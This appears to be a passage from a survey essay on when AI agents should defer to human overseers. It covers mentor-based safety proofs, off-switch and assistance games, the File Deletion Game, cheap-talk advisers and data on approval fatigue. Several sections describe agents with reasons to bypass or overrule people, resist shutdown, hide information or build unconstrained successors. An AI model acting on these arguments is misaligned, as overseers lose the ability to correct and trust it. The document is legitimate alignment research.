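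The 2024 algorithm has a smaller bound on added risk than the later one, but it may ask more questions. Over a million steps in one dimension, again ignoring constant factors, its bounds are 1% added risk and 100,000 questions, compared with 3% and 32,000 for the later algorithm.

### A mentor who is safe and available

These results all compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the upper bound on the agent's chance is 5% plus whatever its own mistakes add. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

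The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, every time it asks. Jiang and colleagues' Spot robot had busy supervisors, and many of its alerts brought no useful help. The proofs also assume that the agent does what the mentor shows it. (Whether a capable agent would choose to defer is a question for game theory.)

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of not acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow a policy it already has or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows only that the policy works in familiar situations.

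An agent needs some caution because, if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, always acting on its first step can give it an infinite expected loss. But an agent that sees only very unfamiliar situations can never safely learn where acting would be beneficial, so its best option is to abstain forever. Between these extremes, if situations come from one fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can bring its average regret down to zero by learning only in situations that are not too unfamiliar.

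The model suits an agent that can leave an email unsent, but not a car in the fast lane, where stopping can be catastrophic.

### Telling which situations are similar

The distance test works only if cases that are close together are similarly dangerous. Suppose the risk of cancer jumps for any spot over 3 mm. An agent that has seen a 3 mm spot and compares only sizes will wrongly treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would put these two far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, or the number L, but something has to give it the right distances.

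Local generalization is a strong assumption for an agent tidying a desktop. Two folders may have the same name, size and age, although one is a copy and the other holds the only version of somebody's thesis. A distance based on names and sizes leaves out whether a backup exists, which is the difference that matters. Yet without some assumption like local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn and situations arrive at random.

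The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation, which would not hold for HARI's robot because it saw only one part of a house at a time.

Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. This is the bread maker problem again, and the proofs assume it is solved.

### Pessimism instead of distance

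Another approach uses pessimism instead of distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealized agent that expects the worst from anything unfamiliar. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. With a probability as high as its designers choose, it also never causes an unprecedented event of any kind that is simple enough to describe, and nobody has to define which events are bad. However, the agent's calculations are practical only for very simple sets of possible worlds.

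*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with stronger guarantees. True rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random moments so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

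The agent's own planning is guaranteed never to trigger an event before a mentor has done so, provided that L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. For an event with a 100-bit description, about as long as a dozen typed characters, L would have to be at least about 10³⁰ even without the constant. The bound on the agent's regret grows with the cube of L, so protecting against more complicated events weakens the guarantee of good performance.

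The bound doesn't get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and the agent needs no measure of distance. But after a million steps on the schedule used in the proof, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead has a 1% chance of handing over to a mentor at each step it controls, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. Mentors would therefore be in control about 70% of the time at that point, though their share eventually falls to zero.

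The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It may never achieve a result that none of its mentors could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop the successor.

### An answer that only shows an action

Nguyen argues for richer communication, in which agents ask for help at the right time and get more than a label or a score in return. These proofs support the first part of that argument, about when to ask. In all of them, the mentor only demonstrates what to do, without giving a reason, describing the goal or stating a rule.

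The slow rates in the table suggest why it might help if the mentor could give more than demonstrations, since each demonstration covers only the situations near it. In ten dimensions over a million steps, the algorithm's ε is about 0.28, and covering the space takes about 285,000 neighbourhoods of that size. If the mentor could say "never delete a folder that has no backup", that one answer would settle many situations that are far apart by any simple measure. The agent would also learn that backups matter, which the distance between the two folders left out. But an agent can misunderstand a rule or apply it too widely, as agents with memory did with permission to skip confirmation. No theorem here shows whether the benefit would outweigh the added risk.

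### Testing when to hand over control

The nearest experimental counterpart to these proofs comes from a group that includes both Nguyen and Plaut. In *YRC-Bench* (YRC stands for "yield and request control"), Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent can tell when to yield control to an expert and when to take it back. The agent, or novice, masters its training tasks without ever working with the expert, then faces unfamiliar tasks with the expert available to help. This is harder than the setting in the proofs, where the agent learns from its mentor as it goes.

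An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. There are 19 environments:

- **MiniGrid (3).** The novice moves through a small grid, for example to fetch a key and open a door. It trains on a 5 × 5 grid and takes the test on an 8 × 8 one.
- **Procgen (11).** These are video games that generate new levels. The novice trains on easy levels and then plays hard ones.
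- **CLIPort (5).** A simulated robot arm packs, stacks and sorts objects, with new shapes and colours in the test.

The experts are programs. Each step under the expert's control reduces the score by a fraction α of the expert's average points per step. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, letting the expert play the whole game leaves 5 points. If α is 1, it leaves none. The researchers ran each method with several values of α and combined the results into one score.

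Since the novice can't practise with the real expert, the researchers set up a rehearsal on the training tasks, in which a half-trained copy of the novice played the novice and the fully trained novice played the expert. They then tested whichever rule for handing over did best in rehearsal. This worked well. Choosing the rule with the real expert and the real test conditions instead improved results noticeably in only a few environments.

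The rules for deciding when to hand over were the weak point. Across 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies, no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, partly because many methods were close variants of one another and split the wins. Handing over at random moments, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In VNLA and HARI, learned requests had clearly beaten random ones, but those agents had practised with their helpers.

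To estimate the best possible score, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning with full access to the expert and the test tasks. Most methods scored well below this estimate in the video games and robot tasks. When the researchers used the rehearsal to choose among policies trained with this access, scores rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A threshold on a single number, such as the novice's confidence, is apparently not a good enough rule for when to hand over control to the expert.

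The proofs assume a detector for unfamiliar situations. One such detector, Deep SVDD, is a neural network that learns to map familiar situations into a small region and treats anything outside it as new. Rules based on the novice's confidence in its next move significantly outperformed it in 10 of the 19 environments. This is weak evidence against detecting novelty in general, because the researchers tried only one detector, with its default settings. A new background can also look unfamiliar without making a game any harder. But confidence cannot replace the detector in the proofs, because an agent can be confident and wrong in a situation it has never seen.

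The benchmark doesn't test permanent mistakes either. A failed attempt reduces the score, and the next attempt starts fresh. A rule that loses only a few points on average could still be unacceptable if one of its errors were fatal, and the combined score wouldn't show that.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies trained with full access did better when they could see the raw game or camera image than when they had only the novice's internal state or its probabilities for the next move. This is a clue about where to look for the missing signal. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop a useful, easily readable sense of its own uncertainty.

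## When an agent should defer to a person who knows different things

A capable agent might be able to act without its mentor's permission, so we also need to know when waiting for a person's decision is the agent's best choice. Researchers mostly study this with assistance games, where the agent and the person share a payoff that depends on something only the person knows.

The agent has a reason to defer to a person because it may be wrong about what she wants. This argument is simple when she knows everything the agent knows, but much more complicated when each of them knows something the other doesn't, as is usual when someone delegates work.

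### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The person knows whether the action would be good for her, while the robot can only estimate how likely that is.

Let G be the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit in that case, and L the probability that it is bad multiplied by its average harm. Acting at once earns G − L on average. If the person is rational, she allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting earns G. Waiting therefore beats the better of the other two options by

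min(G, L).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

In the confidential draft example, the agent is 70% sure the person meant her colleague, and sending the draft to the right Sam is worth 10 and to the wrong one −20. Suppose the agent proposes the colleague and she can only approve or stop it. G is then 7 and L is 6, so sending the draft at once is worth 1 on average and waiting for her decision is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the gain from waiting is a form of the value of information, since the agent learns from her decision whether the action is good. Waiting gains 6 here, less than the 9 gained by asking which Sam she meant, because after a veto nobody gets the draft.

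### When waiting stops being the best choice

The incentive to wait shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure of the colleague, L falls to 0.2, and waiting is worth only 0.2 more than acting. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting.

The more confident an agent is, the fewer mistakes a person can make before the agent should stop deferring to her. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict equally often whatever the stakes. An agent that is 70% sure should still wait for her verdict if she errs less than 46% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should wait only if she errs less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where people err mostly when little is at stake. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch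 Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person leaves its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

Ignoring the toddler is sensible because the car is right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers agents that are wrong because a programmer made a mistake in the range of goals they consider possible. Such an agent may learn nothing from an instruction to shut down, and so have no reason to obey it. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.)

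An agent designed to be less certain than its evidence warrants would defer more but be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person and robot together received the most reward when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra deference reduced that reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, test three of the game's other assumptions. ("Corrigible" agents let people correct them or turn them off.) One is that the game lasts a single round. Suppose instead that it lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1. The robot proposes a, and the person tells it to shut off. It learns that a is bad, but b might be good in the 99 rounds left, so it does better to stay on and propose b. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person also say "wait".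 She would say "wait" if she thought something else was worth trying, so the robot can infer from "shut off" that she doesn't, and it has no reason to stay on. This is a small point in favour of richer communication.

They also drop the assumption that the person is always rational. Judging a plan with many steps is harder than judging one action, so she will make more mistakes, and an agent that expects mistakes may overrule her. She could approve one small step at a time, but then she would have to answer constantly.

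That runs into the third assumption, that her feedback is free. If each answer lowers the payoff by c, the agent should wait only when min(G, L) is greater than c. The agent that is 99% sure about the draft would send it without asking if interrupting her lowered the payoff by more than 0.2. Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as simply a failure, since a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. They add that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

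### The File Deletion Game

In the off-switch game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and keeps the others: the person is perfectly rational, her feedback is free, there is one round, and both parties want the same thing.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works properly on only one of the two, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

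| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits, so the person has to decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The pair earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

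They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Their average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no other plan does as well. The agent loses 1 when it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person could have prevented, but it gains 3 when it runs legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused. When the agent waits, she can infer that the code is modern.

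So an agent can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. Handing everything to the agent doesn't work either, because if it never waited, it could earn at most 1/2, by running all legacy code and no modern code.

### Telling the person or asking her

The obvious remedy is to let them talk. Garber and colleagues prove in their Corollary 5.6 that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. They don't apply this to the File Deletion Game, but the results follow from the corollary and the payoff table:

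| What they can say | Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent always waits | 1 |
| Nothing | The agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| The agent tells the person the code type | The agent always waits | 2 |
| The person tells the agent her version | The agent never waits | 2 |

When the person can see the code type, she approves the two good combinations and refuses the two bad ones, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. An agent that knows her version can make the same choices without her.

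The agent can inform the person and let her decide, or question her and make the decision itself. Both raise the payoff by 1/4 over the best silent plan, so they are equal under the value-of-information rule, but who makes the decision matters for safety. An agent that asks excellent questions may look deferential, but each answer makes it less dependent on her judgement. Developers who reward an agent only for results give it no reason to prefer explaining to asking.

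An agent can make all the decisions even when a person must approve every action. Suppose the person has told the agent her version, and the agent proposes running the code only when it already knows the code will work. Her best response is to approve every proposal, and the pair still earns 2.

I suspect that practical pressures favour the agent asking questions over explaining what it knows. A person can give a version number in a second, but an agent that has read ten thousand lines of code can't pass on all it saw in a form she can use. When asking is easier than explaining, taking the easier option moves decisions to the agent.

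### How more information can reduce deference

Full information lets the agent always defer, but Garber and colleagues show that adding only part of that information can make the agent defer less often.

In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
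| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of her version, the best plan is for the agent always to wait. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also approve on 1.1, where code B is useful, and refuse on 1.0, where it does serious damage. But these are the wrong choices for code A, and she doesn't know which code she is approving, so the agent does best to run code A without waiting for her and wait only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the agent defers half as often because the person is better informed.

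Taking information away from the agent can also backfire. In another of their examples, a bug-fixing agent that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" waits less often than one that can.

A limited channel has a similar effect. Suppose the agent sees one of three types of code and the person has one of four systems, with all combinations equally likely:

| Person's system | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
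|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| C | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| D | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the agent cannot tell the person anything, it should always wait. The person then approves only on system D, and they earn 5.00 on average, compared with 4.92 if the agent ran code 3 by itself.

When the agent has two possible messages, it does best to use them for codes 1 and 2, which would be disastrous to mix up, and to run code 3 without asking. The pair then earns 6.58. If the agent had to wait every time, code 3 would have to share a message with one of the dangerous codes, and the pair would earn 6.50. With a third message, each code gets its own, so the agent goes back to always waiting and the pair earns 6.92. With only two messages, the agent stops deferring on code 3 because it can't give every code its own message, so it uses the two it has where mistakes are worst.

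The table is a rescaled version of an example by Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised from 2 to 3. In the original, always waiting ties with the other plan when there are two messages, so the example doesn't quite prove their claim. The higher payoff breaks the tie. Making the dangerous codes rarer and the stakes higher can produce cases where a single extra message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

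All of these results describe the best possible joint plan, and they assume that both parties know the whole payoff table and have settled on the same plan. Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, and a language model trained on conversations and code may never find it, so the results are not a forecast that giving people better information will make today's agents less obedient. Garber and colleagues ask how often cases like these arise outside the paper.

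The effect doesn't depend on the person being especially clever, though. In the example with three versions, the same plans remain best even when she infers nothing from the agent's waiting. Lost deference can also matter even when the payoff goes up, because the payoff includes only what the designers managed to write down, and the person may want things it leaves out, such as having the last word.

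### Assistants that hide things

An agent that can't explain itself can still influence a decision by changing what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find three reasons why an assistant might do this even if it fully shares the person's goals.

One reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person asks her computer which versions of CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips, she can install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best plan is to hide the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work. Each deletion on its own leaves her with less information, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than she would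 from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if the assistant can freely tell her everything it knows. They doubt that communication removes it in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The second reason, to learn the person's preferences, is more troubling. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors. To learn whether she generally prefers such machines or ones with graphics chips, the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. It can then schedule her later jobs correctly, but she doesn't know that her choice was a test. Here, too, open communication in both directions removes the need for the deception.

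Communication doesn't remove the third reason, which is that people make mistakes. For example, someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. In a standard model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when less is at stake. Under this model, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. The summary does better only because it leads her to treat every case as moderately important, so the result depends heavily on that model of error.

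They also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a shopper. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products only made her choices worse. Hiding products helped more as the assistant knew more. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

An assistant that shares a person's goals sometimes has reason to show her its failures. In another example, an agent installs software on a remote machine where error logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person can't tell which happened, so she should skip the experiment and earn 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation worked, which earns her 1/2 on average. The agent's best plan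 is therefore to turn logging back on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward a model for hiding error messages.

### When interests diverge

So far we have assumed that the agent and the person want the same thing. That isn't quite true of a shopping assistant that earns a commission, or of an agent whose training gave it slightly wrong goals.

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and the listener can't check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in a simple form. An adviser knows a number ω, such as how much storage a customer needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer wants to buy ω, and the adviser wants her to buy ω + b. Each loses the square of the difference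 between the amount she buys and the amount they wanted her to buy.

If the customer believed exact figures, the adviser would add b to each of them. She would expect this and subtract it, he would add more, and she would end up learning nothing from exact figures. Vague statements can still be informative. Suppose b is 0.12 and the adviser says only whether her need is below or above 0.26. She buys the midpoint of the range he reports, either 0.13 or 0.63. If her need is exactly 0.26, he would like her to buy 0.38, which is 0.25 from either purchase. He prefers the lower purchase when her need is below 0.26 and the higher one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

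In general, each range must be 4b longer than the one before it, which limits how many can fit between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest number of ranges for several values of b. It also shows how much of the available information gets through, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), in theory and in tests of language models.

| Difference in interests, b | Most ranges possible | Information in theory | Information from language models |
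|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly say anything. A bigger vocabulary wouldn't help, because he can already use any words he likes, and the limit comes from the listener's reasons to doubt him. This seriously limits the case for rich communication, even though a wider channel eventually solves the problem in the File Deletion Game.

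Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the adviser's role and told them the payoffs. (The table leaves out a Llama model that often ignored the required format.) The models mostly stated the true number plus b rather than a range. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. But the four reasoning models could communicate strategically when given more help. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, they gave a correct range in between 20% and 99% of their messages.

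I find the high scores in the table less reassuring than they look, because they depend on the listener having learned from many examples how to correct for the exaggeration. A customer who takes the assistant's advice literally buys 0.12 too much every time.

### Replies and newer results

Critics of assistance games often raise the problem of "fully updated deference". An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has learned all it can. That may be fine if it has learned the person's wishes correctly, but if its model of her is wrong, she may be unable to correct it. In a comment on the post written with Freedman, Gleave describes an agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the agent concludes that she has trouble admitting she likes something so plain.

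Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it badly, and that strict obedience may be the wrong target. An agent that asks only when it has real doubts would be more useful than one that always asks, provided its doubts are well calibrated. Gleave concedes that nobody has a good theory that combines helpfulness with caution about a faulty model. Another commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 paper in favour of assistance games, lists the standard technical remedies, such as having the agent consider many models of the person. The commenter also concedes that the 2020 paper didn't claim an advantage on shutdown, because the best agents under assistance games and under ordinary reward learning would both tend to avoid being shut down.

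*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues that an agent becomes easier to correct if it treats people's actions as deliberate signals. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block must go at the side for shape 1, but can go at the side or on top for shape 2. Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants shape 2. If it assumes that she is working as though alone, a block at the side raises its probability for shape 1 only from 25% to 40%, so it builds shape 2. A block on top also leads to shape 2, so she can't get shape 1 even if she wants it.

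A robot that expects signals reasons like the listener in the example of the pots by the sink. Someone who wanted shape 2 would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean they want shape 1. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed.

The robot may also mistake an ordinary move for a signal. Suppose 75% of people want shape 2, and nobody thinks about signalling. Half of those who want shape 2 will put the block at the side, and this robot will build them the wrong shape. It succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the robot that ignores signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot's responsiveness gives people more control over what happens, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her, but less so for a first-time user.

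Other work addresses the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve. Earlier studies mostly had ten or fewer possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the person does. Over many rounds, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have earned. This doesn't guarantee that the assistant will defer to the person.

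Some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to make an agent defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when people should use their limited capacity for oversight, and its agent doesn't learn the person's preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks deference, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding side effects above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that such an agent stays correctable in a single round of an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, even though the person and the agent see different things. How much an agent loses by deferring depends on what it can say. In the File Deletion Game, an agent that always waits loses 3/4 of a point if it has to stay silent, and nothing if it can tell the person which code it has.

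## The limits of the person who answers

The File Deletion Game assumes a person who is always available, takes in everything the agent tells her and judges it correctly. Real people have other work to do and often several agents to supervise. They get tired of approving requests, and the way an agent words a question can change their answer.

### Several agents and one person

Attention is the easiest of these limits to put into numbers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the example of a manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks a fact it needs to finish, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The fact may be in the records of earlier orders.

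In each period, an agent can search those records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as adding up suppliers' costs. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the fact before she answers, it withdraws the question. The system tries to minimize the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and the manager's answering time.

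Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is on record at all. Let p be the probability that it is on record, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 0.25 chance of success, the second 0.17 and the third 0.10.

An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the manager is away as long as

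q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here η is the cost of her answering, w the cost of one period of delay, a the probability that she is available in any period, and c the cost of a search. Suppose η = 1, w = 1 and a = 0.5. A successful search then saves 3, so the expected savings from the first three searches are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.3. If c = 0.4, the agent should stop searching after two failures.

Having other work can make it better for an agent to ask the manager sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for her answer, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from the work. In one of the paper's examples, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number she answers while improving the overall outcome, because an agent can then ask early and keep searching. A low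 number of questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are using someone's attention well.

The manager also has to decide which question to answer first. Suppose three tasks are waiting, and a single search will find any fact that is on record:

- Task A loses 4 per period of delay, and its fact is on record with probability 0.75.
- Task B loses 1 per period, and its fact is on record with probability 0.1.
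- Task C loses 0.5 per period, and only the manager knows its fact.

The table gives the expected total cost if the manager is always available and the agents do as well as they can afterwards.

| Tasks waiting | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, it is slightly better to answer A first, because B loses little by waiting, even though its search will probably fail. When C joins them, it has to queue behind whichever of the other two still needs the manager. There is a 90% chance that B still needs her if she answers A first, but only a 25% chance that A does if she answers B first, so it is now better to answer B first. Any score that an agent works out from its own task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so no such score can always be right.

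Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy first calculates the lowest possible loss for each task if no other task needed the manager, and for each pair of tasks if only those two needed her. It then works out how much loss sharing her adds for each pair. For example, suppose she is available half the time, and two tasks can't continue without her. One loses 4 per period and the other loses 1. She answers the more urgent one first, so the other waits two more periods on average, and sharing adds a loss of 2. To estimate the future loss for a whole set of tasks, the method adds up the losses for the single tasks and the extra losses for all the pairs. It then chooses the combination of searching, working and asking with the lowest total of immediate loss and estimated future loss.

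In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average, and 1.87% more at worst. On average, it saved 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. Those rules are weak comparisons, though. The pairwise prices saved only 1.1% over a version that planned each task carefully but ignored the sharing. That saving reached 12.1% with 48 tasks, so this kind of coordination matters mainly to someone who runs a lot of agents.

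In this model, the manager can run out of attention, but her answers are always correct, no matter how many she has already given.

### When agents ask and when people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster. The table shows the most common reasons for Claude's questions and people's interruptions.

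| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
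| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Almost a third of users' interruptions gave Claude context or corrections, and a good question might have drawn some of these out earlier.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

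That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The default settings at the time made new users approve every action, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who found the agent hard to supervise may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

The data don't show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessarily, and a count of stops can't include the times it should have asked but didn't. Claude also classified the tasks and the reasons. Finally, programmers can test an agent's work by running it, which a lawyer or a doctor usually can't.

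### Approving without looking

An agent that keeps asking for permission may train its user to say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicking. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that few people read permission screens when installing software and that users accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit.

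Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct measurement. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

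Given these figures, asking for approval is worth much less. In the example of the confidential draft, a perfect verdict from the person was worth 6. Suppose she approves every good proposal but stops only 13.6% of bad ones. Her verdict is then worth 0.136 × 6, or about 0.8, and this falls to about 0.3 after 50 prompts. Each unnecessary request therefore takes time and also lowers the value of later ones.

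One reason to be careful with the numbers is that Anthropic published them to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, which has been the default on several of its plans since August. People at work may also be more alert than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. On the other hand, many real mistakes are harder to notice than the dangerous commands in the test, which were obvious.

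In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and it describes what the agent wants to achieve, which a command often doesn't. This mildly supports Nguyen's case for richer communication. However, a plan protects people only if the agent follows it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

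Uninformative prompts also appear in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show users what they were approving. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also allows anything hidden in that script.

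Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

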